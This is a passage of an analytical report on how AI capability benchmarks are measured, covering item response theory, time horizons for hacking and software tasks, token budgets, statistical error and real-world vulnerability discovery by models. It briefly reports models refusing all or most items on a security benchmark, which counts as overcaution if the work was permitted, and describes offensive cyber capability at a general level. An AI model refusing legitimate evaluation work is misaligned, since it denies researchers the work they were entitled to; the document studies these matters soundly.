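A human baseline also depends on who the people are and what help they have. In RAND's study, novices and technical users, including some with a background in security, found the harder capture-the-flag puzzles very difficult, even with eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025. Many such people would have no completion time to record. RAND reports that people with no security expertise can now solve all of those puzzles with newer AI agents. If designers timed people using those agents, the same puzzles would look much easier.

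### Difficulty from the models' own results

Models can attempt an item thousands of times, which no group of experts will do. The simplest way to estimate difficulty from these attempts is to take the share that fail, but that share depends on which models were tested. If two of five strong models fail one item, and two of five weak models fail another, both items have a failure rate of 40%, though the first is almost certainly harder.

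Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, deals with this by estimating the ability of the solvers and the difficulty of the items together. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, gives the standard formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

P(success) is the chance that a particular model solves a particular item. The model's ability and the item's difficulty are on the same scale. When they are equal, the exponential is exp(0) = 1, so the chance of success is 50%. The term a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty.

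| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success if a = 1 | Chance of success if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |

An item with a high a separates models just below its difficulty from those just above it. If a is near zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, so the item does little to help rank them. If a is negative, stronger models do worse, which is often a sign that the answer key is wrong.

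To fit the formula, researchers start with a grid of results that has a row for each item and a column for each model. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most likely. Only the differences between these numbers matter, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Some versions of the formula use the same a for every item, and others add a term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

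*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) applies this method to existing benchmarks, with up to 32 attempts by each model at each item. It stresses that the models need to vary widely in ability. If every model solves an item, the results show only that the item is easy for that group, and if every model fails it, they don't show how much more ability it would take. The second case is more serious because the hardest items matter most for the next generation of models.

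Item response theory doesn't always improve much on failure rates. When every model attempts every item equally often and all items have the same discrimination parameter *a*, the two methods rank the items in the same order. *RIDE* (2025), which studies mathematics problems, objects that a plain average gives every model's answers equal weight, but it found that both measures agreed about equally well with human ratings of difficulty. Item response theory helps more when different models have attempted different items, as is common when researchers combine published results.

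Neither method can correct for the way designers chose the items. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), points out that many benchmark designers select tasks that current models do badly on compared with people. Such a benchmark makes models look weaker relative to people than a fair sample of tasks would. Soohak's designers introduced this kind of bias by removing problems that open-weight models could solve.

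### From difficulty to a time horizon

A difficulty of 1.7 means little to most readers, while "a task that takes an expert an hour" is easy to grasp. METR therefore replaces the difficulty in the formula with the logarithm of the human time. If t is the time an expert needs, and H is the model's 50% time horizon, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

The model's ability is now log₂ H, where H is the task length t at which the model should succeed half the time. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from 10 to 20 hours. Each model has its own a, which is now the slope of its curve.

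Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. For an 80% chance of success, the quantity inside the exponential must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than an hour, which is 60 / 2^2.31, or about 12 minutes.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 99% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
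| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The same model has a horizon of an hour at 50% reliability, 12 minutes at 80% and 18 seconds at 99%. A slope of 1.2 would raise the 80% horizon to about 27 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because estimating them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

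A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long a model can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Designers also cannot lengthen a task by joining unrelated pieces. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or models could share the work.

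The time a task takes people captures only part of what makes it hard for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If time were a complete measure of difficulty, the model would have had roughly an even chance at each of these tasks, and six successes in six attempts would occur less than 2% of the time. A two-hour horizon is therefore a fair summary of performance across many tasks but a poor guide to whether the model can do a particular two-hour task.

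### AISI's hacking horizons

AISI has applied this method to its own set of single hacking tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over the years, it limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. It mainly reports 80% horizons, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

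In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI checked how much its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range understates the uncertainty because it doesn't allow for errors in the human times or an unrepresentative set of tasks, either of which would affect every model's horizon. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. This gives AISI's estimate some support, though the two sets of tasks overlap in subject, since METR's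 also includes cybersecurity.

The main weakness is in the longest tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take people eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few actual human times for those six. Even with the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

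To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, researchers need tasks that it sometimes fails. If it solves almost everything, horizons of 20 hours and 200 hours fit the results almost equally well. AISI says that without a token limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon at all. The limit keeps the models comparable, but the published horizon only describes how a model performs under a fairly tight limit. Recent models benefit most from a higher one, so the limit may hide some of their improvement.

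METR has reached a similar point. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Peters, Lyptus and the fastest-time objection

Peters, a software engineer, made an earlier estimate of hacking horizons in July 2025 as a personal project. He combined 552 tasks from five collections, ranging from one-line commands to Cybench's longest puzzles. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every 5 months since 2019.

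Cybench was the only one of the five collections with recorded competition times. For the other four, Peters timed or estimated some tasks himself and, for most of the collections, used an AI model to help estimate the rest. He used Cybench's fastest times as reference points for the other puzzles. A LessWrong reader objected that the fastest time in a group isn't the typical time an expert would need. Peters agreed, and thought this might be an important reason why his time horizon was about a tenth of METR's for software.

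The objection affects the length of the horizon more than its growth. If every task time in the data is a fifth of what it should be, every model's horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error varied with the length of the task. This is possible here, because all of Peters's longer tasks were competition puzzles, while the short ones were mostly commands that he had timed or estimated in other ways.

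Peters later announced a larger study with a colleague. They planned to add real vulnerabilities from CVE-Bench and CyberGym, run each model several times, and pay a security expert for time estimates, which they would reconcile with the fastest times where those existed. In 2026 Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study that used Peters's five collections plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym. Ten offensive-security professionals helped calibrate the human times for 291 tasks. Clark (2026) quotes the study's main results in *Import AI 452*. The 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trends.

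These figures are hard to reconcile with Peters's. Going from 6 minutes to 3.1 hours is about five doublings, which would take more than two years at Lyptus's faster rate, but less than a year separated the models. Some of the difference may be real, since the newest models were ahead of trend. Much of it probably comes from longer human times and more generous test conditions, as Peters allowed at most 25 tool uses per attempt.

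Estimates for the early models differ even more. If the horizon had doubled every 5 months on the way to 6 minutes in 2025, GPT-2's horizon in 2019 would have been a small fraction of a second. Lyptus puts it at about 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A doubling time that starts in 2019 therefore depends heavily on how researchers timed trivial commands, which have little bearing on hacking risk. Estimates of the doubling time since 2024 are more useful, and Lyptus's 5.7 months is fairly close to AISI's 4.7.

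Lyptus's horizons also depend on the token budget. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget was raised from 2 million to 10 million tokens. That increase equals about ten months of progress on Lyptus's trend. Horizons from two studies can therefore be safely compared only if the token budgets and the source of the human times are similar.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's cyber index estimates the difficulty of about fifteen benchmarks without using the time humans take to solve tasks. The benchmarks include Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitGym, ExploitBench and AISI's ranges. The method resembles item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of single items. It finds the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model that best fit the published scores.

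This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose one model has taken only Cybench, another only ExploitBench, and a third both. The third model's scores show how much harder ExploitBench is, which puts the other two on the same scale. The comparison works only if both tests measure roughly the same skill. If a model is good at competition puzzles but bad at browser exploits, a single number for its ability will be misleading.

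By this measure, Claude Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), meaning it reached the level the trend would have predicted for a model released that much later. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, the gap between the two models is less certain than the central estimates suggest. The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend is stronger, since even the low end of its interval is 3 months.

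Epoch AI also explains why many people had thought the two models were about equal. Some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks such as Cybench, where both models scored near the top. Most of the difference appeared on harder tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

Any errors in the scores that go into the index carry over to it. Epoch AI adjusted some scores for impossible items, but it read several others off published charts, and it couldn't confirm how one company's private test was scored. The benchmarks also count success differently. Some use one attempt, while Anthropic's smart-contract test counts a success in any of eight and OpenAI's test of competition puzzles uses twelve. As long as every model gets the same number of attempts, counting more of them just makes a benchmark look easier. Differences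 between developers' scaffolds are a bigger concern, because they can make one company's models look more able than another's.

Nearly all the benchmarks measure exploitation, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated public test of finding flaws in source code. The 7-month estimate of Mythos Preview's progress therefore applies to building exploits, not to discovering vulnerabilities.

### Do models find "hard" mathematics harder?

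Exam designers traditionally measure difficulty by trying questions on large groups of test-takers (*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, 2025). This is impractical for research mathematics, where only a few people may be able to attempt a given problem. FrontierMath's tiers are instead based on expert judgement, as are the levels in older sets of contest problems.

Models may not agree with such judgements. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* describes a "curse of knowledge", in which questions that are hard for people are trivial for models. A model that answers easily may also be bad at predicting where people will struggle. This is a reason to be cautious about using models to estimate human difficulty, as Peters did for many of his tasks.

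*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compared human difficulty labels with estimates based on models' results. It used MATH-500, a set of 500 contest problems that people have sorted into five levels, and estimated each problem's difficulty with a method related to item response theory. The median difficulty generally rose with the level, so the labels are useful on average, though there were exceptions, such as level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. The estimates varied more widely at the higher levels, so the labels are least informative for the hardest problems, which designers most want to rank.

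*RIDE* found a similar result with difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics. The rank correlation between a problem's rating and the models' average accuracy on it was about −0.5, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as the rating rose. This correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. Some of the rest will be chance, since both the ratings and the accuracies contain errors, but the two rankings are clearly not interchangeable.

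FrontierMath's scores suggest that the usefulness of a tier can change as models improve. In autumn 2025, Tier 4 was evidently harder than Tiers 1 to 3, since GPT-5 Pro scored less than half as much on it as the weaker GPT-5 did on the lower tiers. On the corrected problems in 2026, Claude Fable 5 did about equally well on Tier 4 and Tiers 1 to 3. Tier 4 has so few problems that it could still be somewhat harder for Fable 5, but the large gap of the previous year is gone. The correction may be part of the reason, because the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI removed instead of repairing may well have been among the hardest to solve.

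## How much do budget, tools and chance change a score?

A model with a 20% chance of solving an item on each try has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. Its pass@1 is therefore 20% and its pass@10 is 89%, though its skill is the same. Pass@1 is the more useful score for someone who hands a model a task once and can't easily check the result. A defender who wants to know whether an attacker could get in should usually look at pass@10, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. Pass@10 may overstate that risk if failed attacks set off alarms. It also suits a mathematician who can check ten proofs with Lean, since nine failures would do little harm.

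A model's average pass@1 does not determine its pass@10. Two models can both have an average pass@1 of 20%, but if one has a 20% chance of solving every item on each attempt, its pass@10 is 89%, and if the other always solves a fifth of the items and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is 20%. Readers can tell these models apart only if the tester publishes both figures or the results for each item.

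Ten attempts also use up to ten times as many tokens as one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* makes a fairer comparison by giving one long attempt the same total token budget as ten short ones. On 12 FrontierMath problems, with 10 million tokens in total, six models averaged 62.5% with one long attempt and 65.3% with ten short ones, though the three newest models did worse with ten. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, splitting the budget raised the average from 41.7% to 60.6%. Splitting presumably helps less on FrontierMath because its problems take long calculations.

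Some tests also allow extra attempts within a single run. In the same study, a model could submit many answers, and any correct one counted. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can see whether an exploit worked, but not for someone who asks a question that nobody around them can answer.

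### More time and more tokens

ExploitGym's two-hour limit cut off GPT-5.5 on 36% of the items and Claude Mythos Preview on 24%. To test the effect of the limit, Wang and colleagues ran two models for up to six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off within 30 minutes, at roughly 15 successful exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. The shorter limit barely affected Opus 4.6's score but lowered Mythos Preview's, which made the gap between them look smaller. GPT-5.5 wasn't given a six-hour run because of the expense, so nobody knows which model would lead with the longer limit.

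On cyber ranges, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of completed steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with 10 million tokens. With 100 million it averaged about 16, according to AISI, a gain of just under two steps per doubling. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would need almost 400 times the 100 million budget to average all 32, which is not realistic. Mythos Preview, a better model, completed the range in some of its attempts with 100 million tokens.

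A small budget can still hide an ability completely. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so a test stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions.

Extra tokens help more on some benchmarks than on others. Raising the budget from 1 million tokens, which is usual for FrontierMath, to 10 million increased scores on the 12 problems by an average of 11.7 points, with wide variation between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

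### Why testers still cap the budget

AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens keeps models comparable and time horizons measurable, but it cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. Raising AISI's cap to 50 million tokens moved the leading 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, though the 14 probably relies on extrapolation, because AISI's longest task in May took 12 hours. The higher cap also made the trend among the past year's models about 60% steeper, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third. A trend measured under a token cap can therefore understate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

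AISI recommends publishing a curve of scores against budget, since a curve that is still rising at the end shows that the last score is only a lower bound. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Producing such a curve is expensive mainly because it takes many tasks and repeats. A single run with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average in that study.

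Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra money goes mostly to attempts that would fail anyway. The budget that gives the lowest cost per success is sensible for an ordinary user. It is less useful for estimating the worst case, because a government trying to break into a particular network might pay far more.

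### What the money buys

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared models by dollars spent. They ran each model three times on 39 Cybench puzzles with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then used the records to calculate what it would have scored with a limit of $0.80. The higher limit added 18.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 (from 55.6% to 74.4%), 10.3 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and only 2.6 for GPT-5.5, which had solved most of its puzzles cheaply. The $0.80 scores may be too low, because the agents didn't know their budgets and might have paced themselves better if told they had $0.80.

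Kassianik and colleagues also tested defence, using a public set of 31 questions about two simulated security incidents. The agent has to search computer logs to work out what the attacker did. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 93.9%, and made 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek made over 4,000.

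Kassianik and colleagues conclude from this that a larger budget helps attack more than defence. One old set of questions is weak evidence for such a general claim, and contamination makes the result harder to interpret. Opus 4.8 earned half the points without any tools or logs, and a model that can recall or guess that many answers has less to gain from further searching.

### Prompts, settings and refusals

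GPT-5.5 solved 120 ExploitGym items with OpenAI's safety filters off and none with the default filters on. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. The unfiltered result is evidence of what the model can do, and the filtered result is evidence of what an ordinary customer can get it to do with a plain request.

A model trained to refuse some requests can still refuse them when the filters are turned off. GPT-5.4 refused 36 items on ExploitGym, but this probably had little effect on its total of 54 successes. It solved about 6% of the items it didn't refuse, and at that rate it would have solved about two of the 36.

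Refusals mattered much more in Kassianik and colleagues' study. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench attempts and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%, so it must have succeeded in the other 11. The researchers reran the GPT-5.6 models after OpenAI verified their account.

| Model | Cybench before | Cybench after | Defence before | Defence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
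| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Verification is the obvious explanation for Sol's jump, but the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment. All three models lost 12 to 14 points on defence, which verification shouldn't cause, so something else may have changed between the two sets of runs.

A score also depends on how much information the prompt gives the agent. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested four models on simulated networks with three levels of information. At the lowest level, the agent got only the entry address and the objective. Adding a map of the network made only a modest difference, but adding the location of each service, its known flaws and the login details the agent needed helped every model substantially. A range score therefore means little unless the tester reports what the agent was told at the start.

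ExploitGym's setup also differed between models. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, and Wang and colleagues set Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning below the maximum because the model often stopped early. None of the agents had specialised exploitation tools, which might have raised their scores.

### How wide is the margin of error?

Chance affects a score even when the budget, prompt and filters stay fixed. The standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), the formula used for the 40-item hacking test. By this formula, a score of 50% on the 43 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 has a 95% margin of about 15 points either way, and Mythos Preview's 17.5% on ExploitGym (157 out of 898) has a margin of about 2.5 points. Halving either margin would take four times as many items.

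The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model solves all 43 problems, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a model that solves 93% of such problems would have about a 4% chance of a perfect score.

Repeating the test removes only part of the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation between items from the variation between one model's attempts at the same item:

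variance of the score = (V + W/K) / n

V measures how much the chance of success differs from item to item, W is the average variance between attempts at the same item, and K is the number of attempts at each. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. A test of 25 problems, the size of Riemann-Bench, would then have a margin of about 20 points with one attempt at each problem and 11 points with a hundred. The remaining error comes from which 25 problems the authors happened to write, and only more problems would reduce it. (It doesn't matter to someone who cares only about those 25.)

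Miller also warns about related items. The 1,148 items in RangeBench, the test in *RangeFactory*, are 287 attack chains, each placed in four different networks. If all the items were independent, a score of 25% would have a margin of error of 2.5 points. If a model that solves a chain in one network always solves it in the other three, the test has only 287 independent items and the margin is 5 points. The true margin is probably between the two, and can be estimated with a clustered standard error, which allows for the similarity within each group.

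Published margins of error are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical testing software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Mythos Preview solved 157 ExploitGym items and GPT-5.5 solved 120, a difference of 4.1 percentage points. Treating the scores as two separate samples gives a 95% interval of 0.8 to 7.5 points for this difference. But both models faced the same items. Wang and colleagues report that both solved 91 of them, which leaves 66 that only Mythos Preview solved and 29 that only GPT-5.5 solved.

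| | GPT-5.5 solved it | GPT-5.5 failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview solved it | 91 | 66 | 157 |
| Mythos Preview failed | 29 | 712 | 741 |
| Total | 120 | 778 | 898 |

(The paper gives 56 and 26 as the items that only Mythos Preview or only GPT-5.5 solved. Those smaller counts leave out items that one of the other five models also solved.)

The 803 items on which the two models had the same result don't show which is better. Mythos Preview did better on 66 of the other 95. If the models were equally good, each would do better on about half of those 95, and a split this uneven would occur only about once in several thousand tests. Miller recommends calculating the interval from the item-by-item differences (a paired comparison), which narrows it to between 2.0 and 6.2 points. Treating the scores as two separate samples (an unpaired comparison) would take about two and a half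 times as many items to get the same precision. With only 300 items in the same proportions, Mythos Preview's lead would still be statistically significant in the paired comparison but not in the unpaired one.

Pairing deals only with chance, not with Mythos Preview's extra instructions or the successes that its more lenient judge may have wrongly accepted.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the limited overlap shows that the two models use different strategies. This may be right, but the counts alone don't establish it, because the same model can solve different items on different runs. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 200 items and takes the test twice. On average, it will solve 50 items only in the first run and another 50 only in the second. Showing that the models' strengths differ would require running each model twice and checking whether the items solved by the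 two models overlap less than those solved in two runs of the same model.

Designers can also use Miller's method to work out how many items they need before they write any. In his best-known example, it takes about 1,000 items to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, but this assumes no variation between attempts. With the variation from his other example and one attempt per item, the same formula gives about 3,900 items. The table uses those assumptions to show the smallest difference a test would detect 80% of the time.

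| Items | One attempt each | Ten attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 43 (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 28 points | 16 points |
| 198 (Miller's example) | 13 points | 7.5 points |
| 898 (ExploitGym) | 6 points | 4 points |

ExploitGym did better than this with one attempt, because both models failed most items and so rarely disagreed. Under these assumptions, Tier 4 can reliably detect only large differences, however carefully Epoch AI checks the problems.

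Comparing many models also raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. ExploitGym's seven models form 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good and each comparison had a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, about one pair would appear to differ on average. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence for each pair as the number of pairs grows.

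## Do the scores predict performance outside the test?

Repeated runs and paired comparisons can show which of two models does better on a set of items, but not how well either would do outside the test. If the items are sound and the model took no shortcuts, a high score usually establishes that the model can do tasks like those in the benchmark. A high score can also support the prediction that the model would succeed against real targets or in real research, but checking that prediction takes evidence from outside the benchmark.

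### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a vulnerability in a program and then build an exploit for it. Most hacking benchmarks test only the second step. ExploitGym gives the agent an input that triggers the vulnerability, and ExploitBench gives it the patch, so neither score measures whether the agent could have found the vulnerability by itself.

In June 2026, Epoch AI judged Claude Mythos Preview a large advance in building exploits. Epoch AI couldn't tell how large an advance it was in finding flaws in source code, because there was no unsaturated benchmark for that skill. A few of the tests in Epoch AI's index require some work finding flaws. OpenAI runs CVE-Bench without describing the flaw or supplying the source code, and in Anthropic's smart-contract test the agent has to find the weakness before it can steal anything. But Mythos Preview had already exploited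 every contract in the smart-contract test.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model mostly saturated Anthropic's own benchmarks. The researchers therefore turned to unknown flaws in real software, which a model can't have memorised. They gave each agent a program, its source code and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

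A search like this produces a count of flaws rather than a score, because nobody knows how many OpenBSD contains or what share the model missed. Outsiders also couldn't check most of Anthropic's findings in April, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret. Security contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of them. That is impressive, but Anthropic sends the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the 198 may not represent the rest.

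Carlini and colleagues also report a more controlled comparison. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6 reached level 1 between 150 and 175 times, level 2 about 100 times and level 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at levels 3 and 4, and it took full control of ten programs (level 5). Extra runs can't explain the difference, since each model had the same number. Mythos Preview may still have used more tokens per run, and the test mixes finding vulnerabilities with exploiting them, especially at the higher levels.

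### What companies found in their own code

Anthropic gave a group of companies early access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 of them. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 average in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May. These counts may rise, because records often appear some time after the discovery.

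The increase coincides with the model's release, but also with a sharp rise in spending. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, and OpenAI was funding a similar programme. Companies would presumably also have found more flaws with an older model if they had spent several times as much on searching. Separating the two causes would require running an old model and a new one on the same code with the same budget.

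Mozilla's and Palo Alto Networks' own accounts have the same weakness, because neither company said how well older models would have done with the same effort. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks reported that several leading models together did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

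The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, got much less from the model. It found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools had. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs, and its developers had already used several AI scanners. If few flaws remain as a result, a good tool and an excellent one will find about the same number, just as they would score about the same on a saturated benchmark.

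Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview improves on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. It seems to raise fewer false alarms partly because it is good at writing working exploits, which prove that suspected flaws are real. A high exploitation score may therefore predict how useful a model is to defenders, even though it doesn't measure how many flaws the model can find. The curl result gives only limited support for this, since four of Mythos Preview's five reports were wrong.

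### RAND's comparison of agents with people

In RAND's first study, participants had a 2025 chatbot and up to eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag challenges. The chatbot made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

RAND's researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and solving them all cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process hung.

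The later study used newer models, and its agent could run commands itself, whereas the chatbot in the earlier study could only advise a person. The comparison can't show which change mattered more, but anyone who could install the agent had access to both.

RAND infers that people with no expertise could get the same results. This is plausible because the prompts were so simple, though it would be more convincing if novices had run the agent. RAND also considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon. The evidence for this is weaker because the test used challenges designed to be solvable and targets that did not respond to attacks.

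For that reason, RAND wants future tests to include active defenders who can detect and counter attacks. It also points out that AI may be making defenders better, which tests of attack alone don't measure. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, focuses on defence. In it, models have to write rules for detecting attacks.

Adding defenders would make tests more complex and expensive, as RAND acknowledges. Scores would also depend on how good the defenders were, so results against different security teams would be hard to compare, and the more realistic tests might be less reliable.

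### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

The main reason to think that hacking tests overstate the danger is that nobody is defending the target. An agent can make thousands of conspicuous attempts in a test, but on a monitored network someone might disconnect it after one alarm. Even Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, had no security team. Designers also often tell the agent where the flaw is, or turn off the target's defences.

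Sceptics also argue that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, yet its release caused no catastrophe. This is weak evidence, because the two models looked equal mainly on nearly saturated tests, and GPT-5.5's default safety filters kept most users from using the abilities the benchmarks measured.

The tests may also understate the danger. Testers cap the budget, and when AISI raised its cap, the leading model's time horizon grew several times over. Testers also leave out human help, but an experienced attacker could give an agent specialised tools or correct it when it misunderstood a network. Most importantly, testers choose the target, while a criminal can try hundreds of organisations and only needs to break into the weakest.

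These arguments apply to different targets. A small organisation with unpatched computers and nobody monitoring them is much like the targets in the tests, so the tests' capped budgets and lack of human help are probably the larger source of error. For a bank with a round-the-clock security team, the lack of defenders in the tests could matter more, and existing scores can't be used to estimate how much.

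### Why GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and 3%

In mathematics, the same model can score very high on one benchmark and very low on another. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but resolved only 2 of the 68 open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. First Proof's October problems, which all had known solutions of at most 12 pages, fall between these two benchmarks in difficulty.

| Test | What people knew beforehand | What the model had to produce | Astra's score |
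|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The answer | A final answer | 97.6% |
| First Proof, third batch | A short proof | A proof that experts accept | 7 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | No solution | A proof or disproof in Lean | 2 of 68 |

The percentages on Tier 4 and the Erdős problems can't be compared directly, because someone had solved every Tier 4 problem before it entered the test, while the Erdős problems were all still unsolved when Bloom selected them. Every mathematician in the world would have scored zero on the Erdős problems at that time. Astra's 3% is low only compared with a solver who can settle any question, including those that specialists have failed to answer for decades.

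FrontierMath Erdős also requires a complete proof in Lean, while Tier 4 requires only the right answer. The Erdős test gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, though Adamczewski and Bloom say mathematicians would often regard such a result as the definitive word on the conjecture. Because the tests differ in so many ways, the drop from 97.6% to 3% can't be attributed to the lack of a known solution alone.

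A success rate on open problems also depends heavily on who chose them. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier AI system that resolved nine of the 353 statements of Erdős problems it attempted, or 2.5%. That is close to Astra's rate, but those 353 were the ones volunteers had already written in Lean, whereas Bloom picked the hardest and most interesting problems he could find. His selection also reflects his interests. Seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. One new idea about Sidon sets could conceivably raise a model's score by ten points, though Adamczewski and Bloom would find that surprising.

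Neither score measures how well a model chooses questions, because people chose all the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his own work, figuring out what a crucial lemma should say is often much harder than proving it.

### The proofs of October 2026

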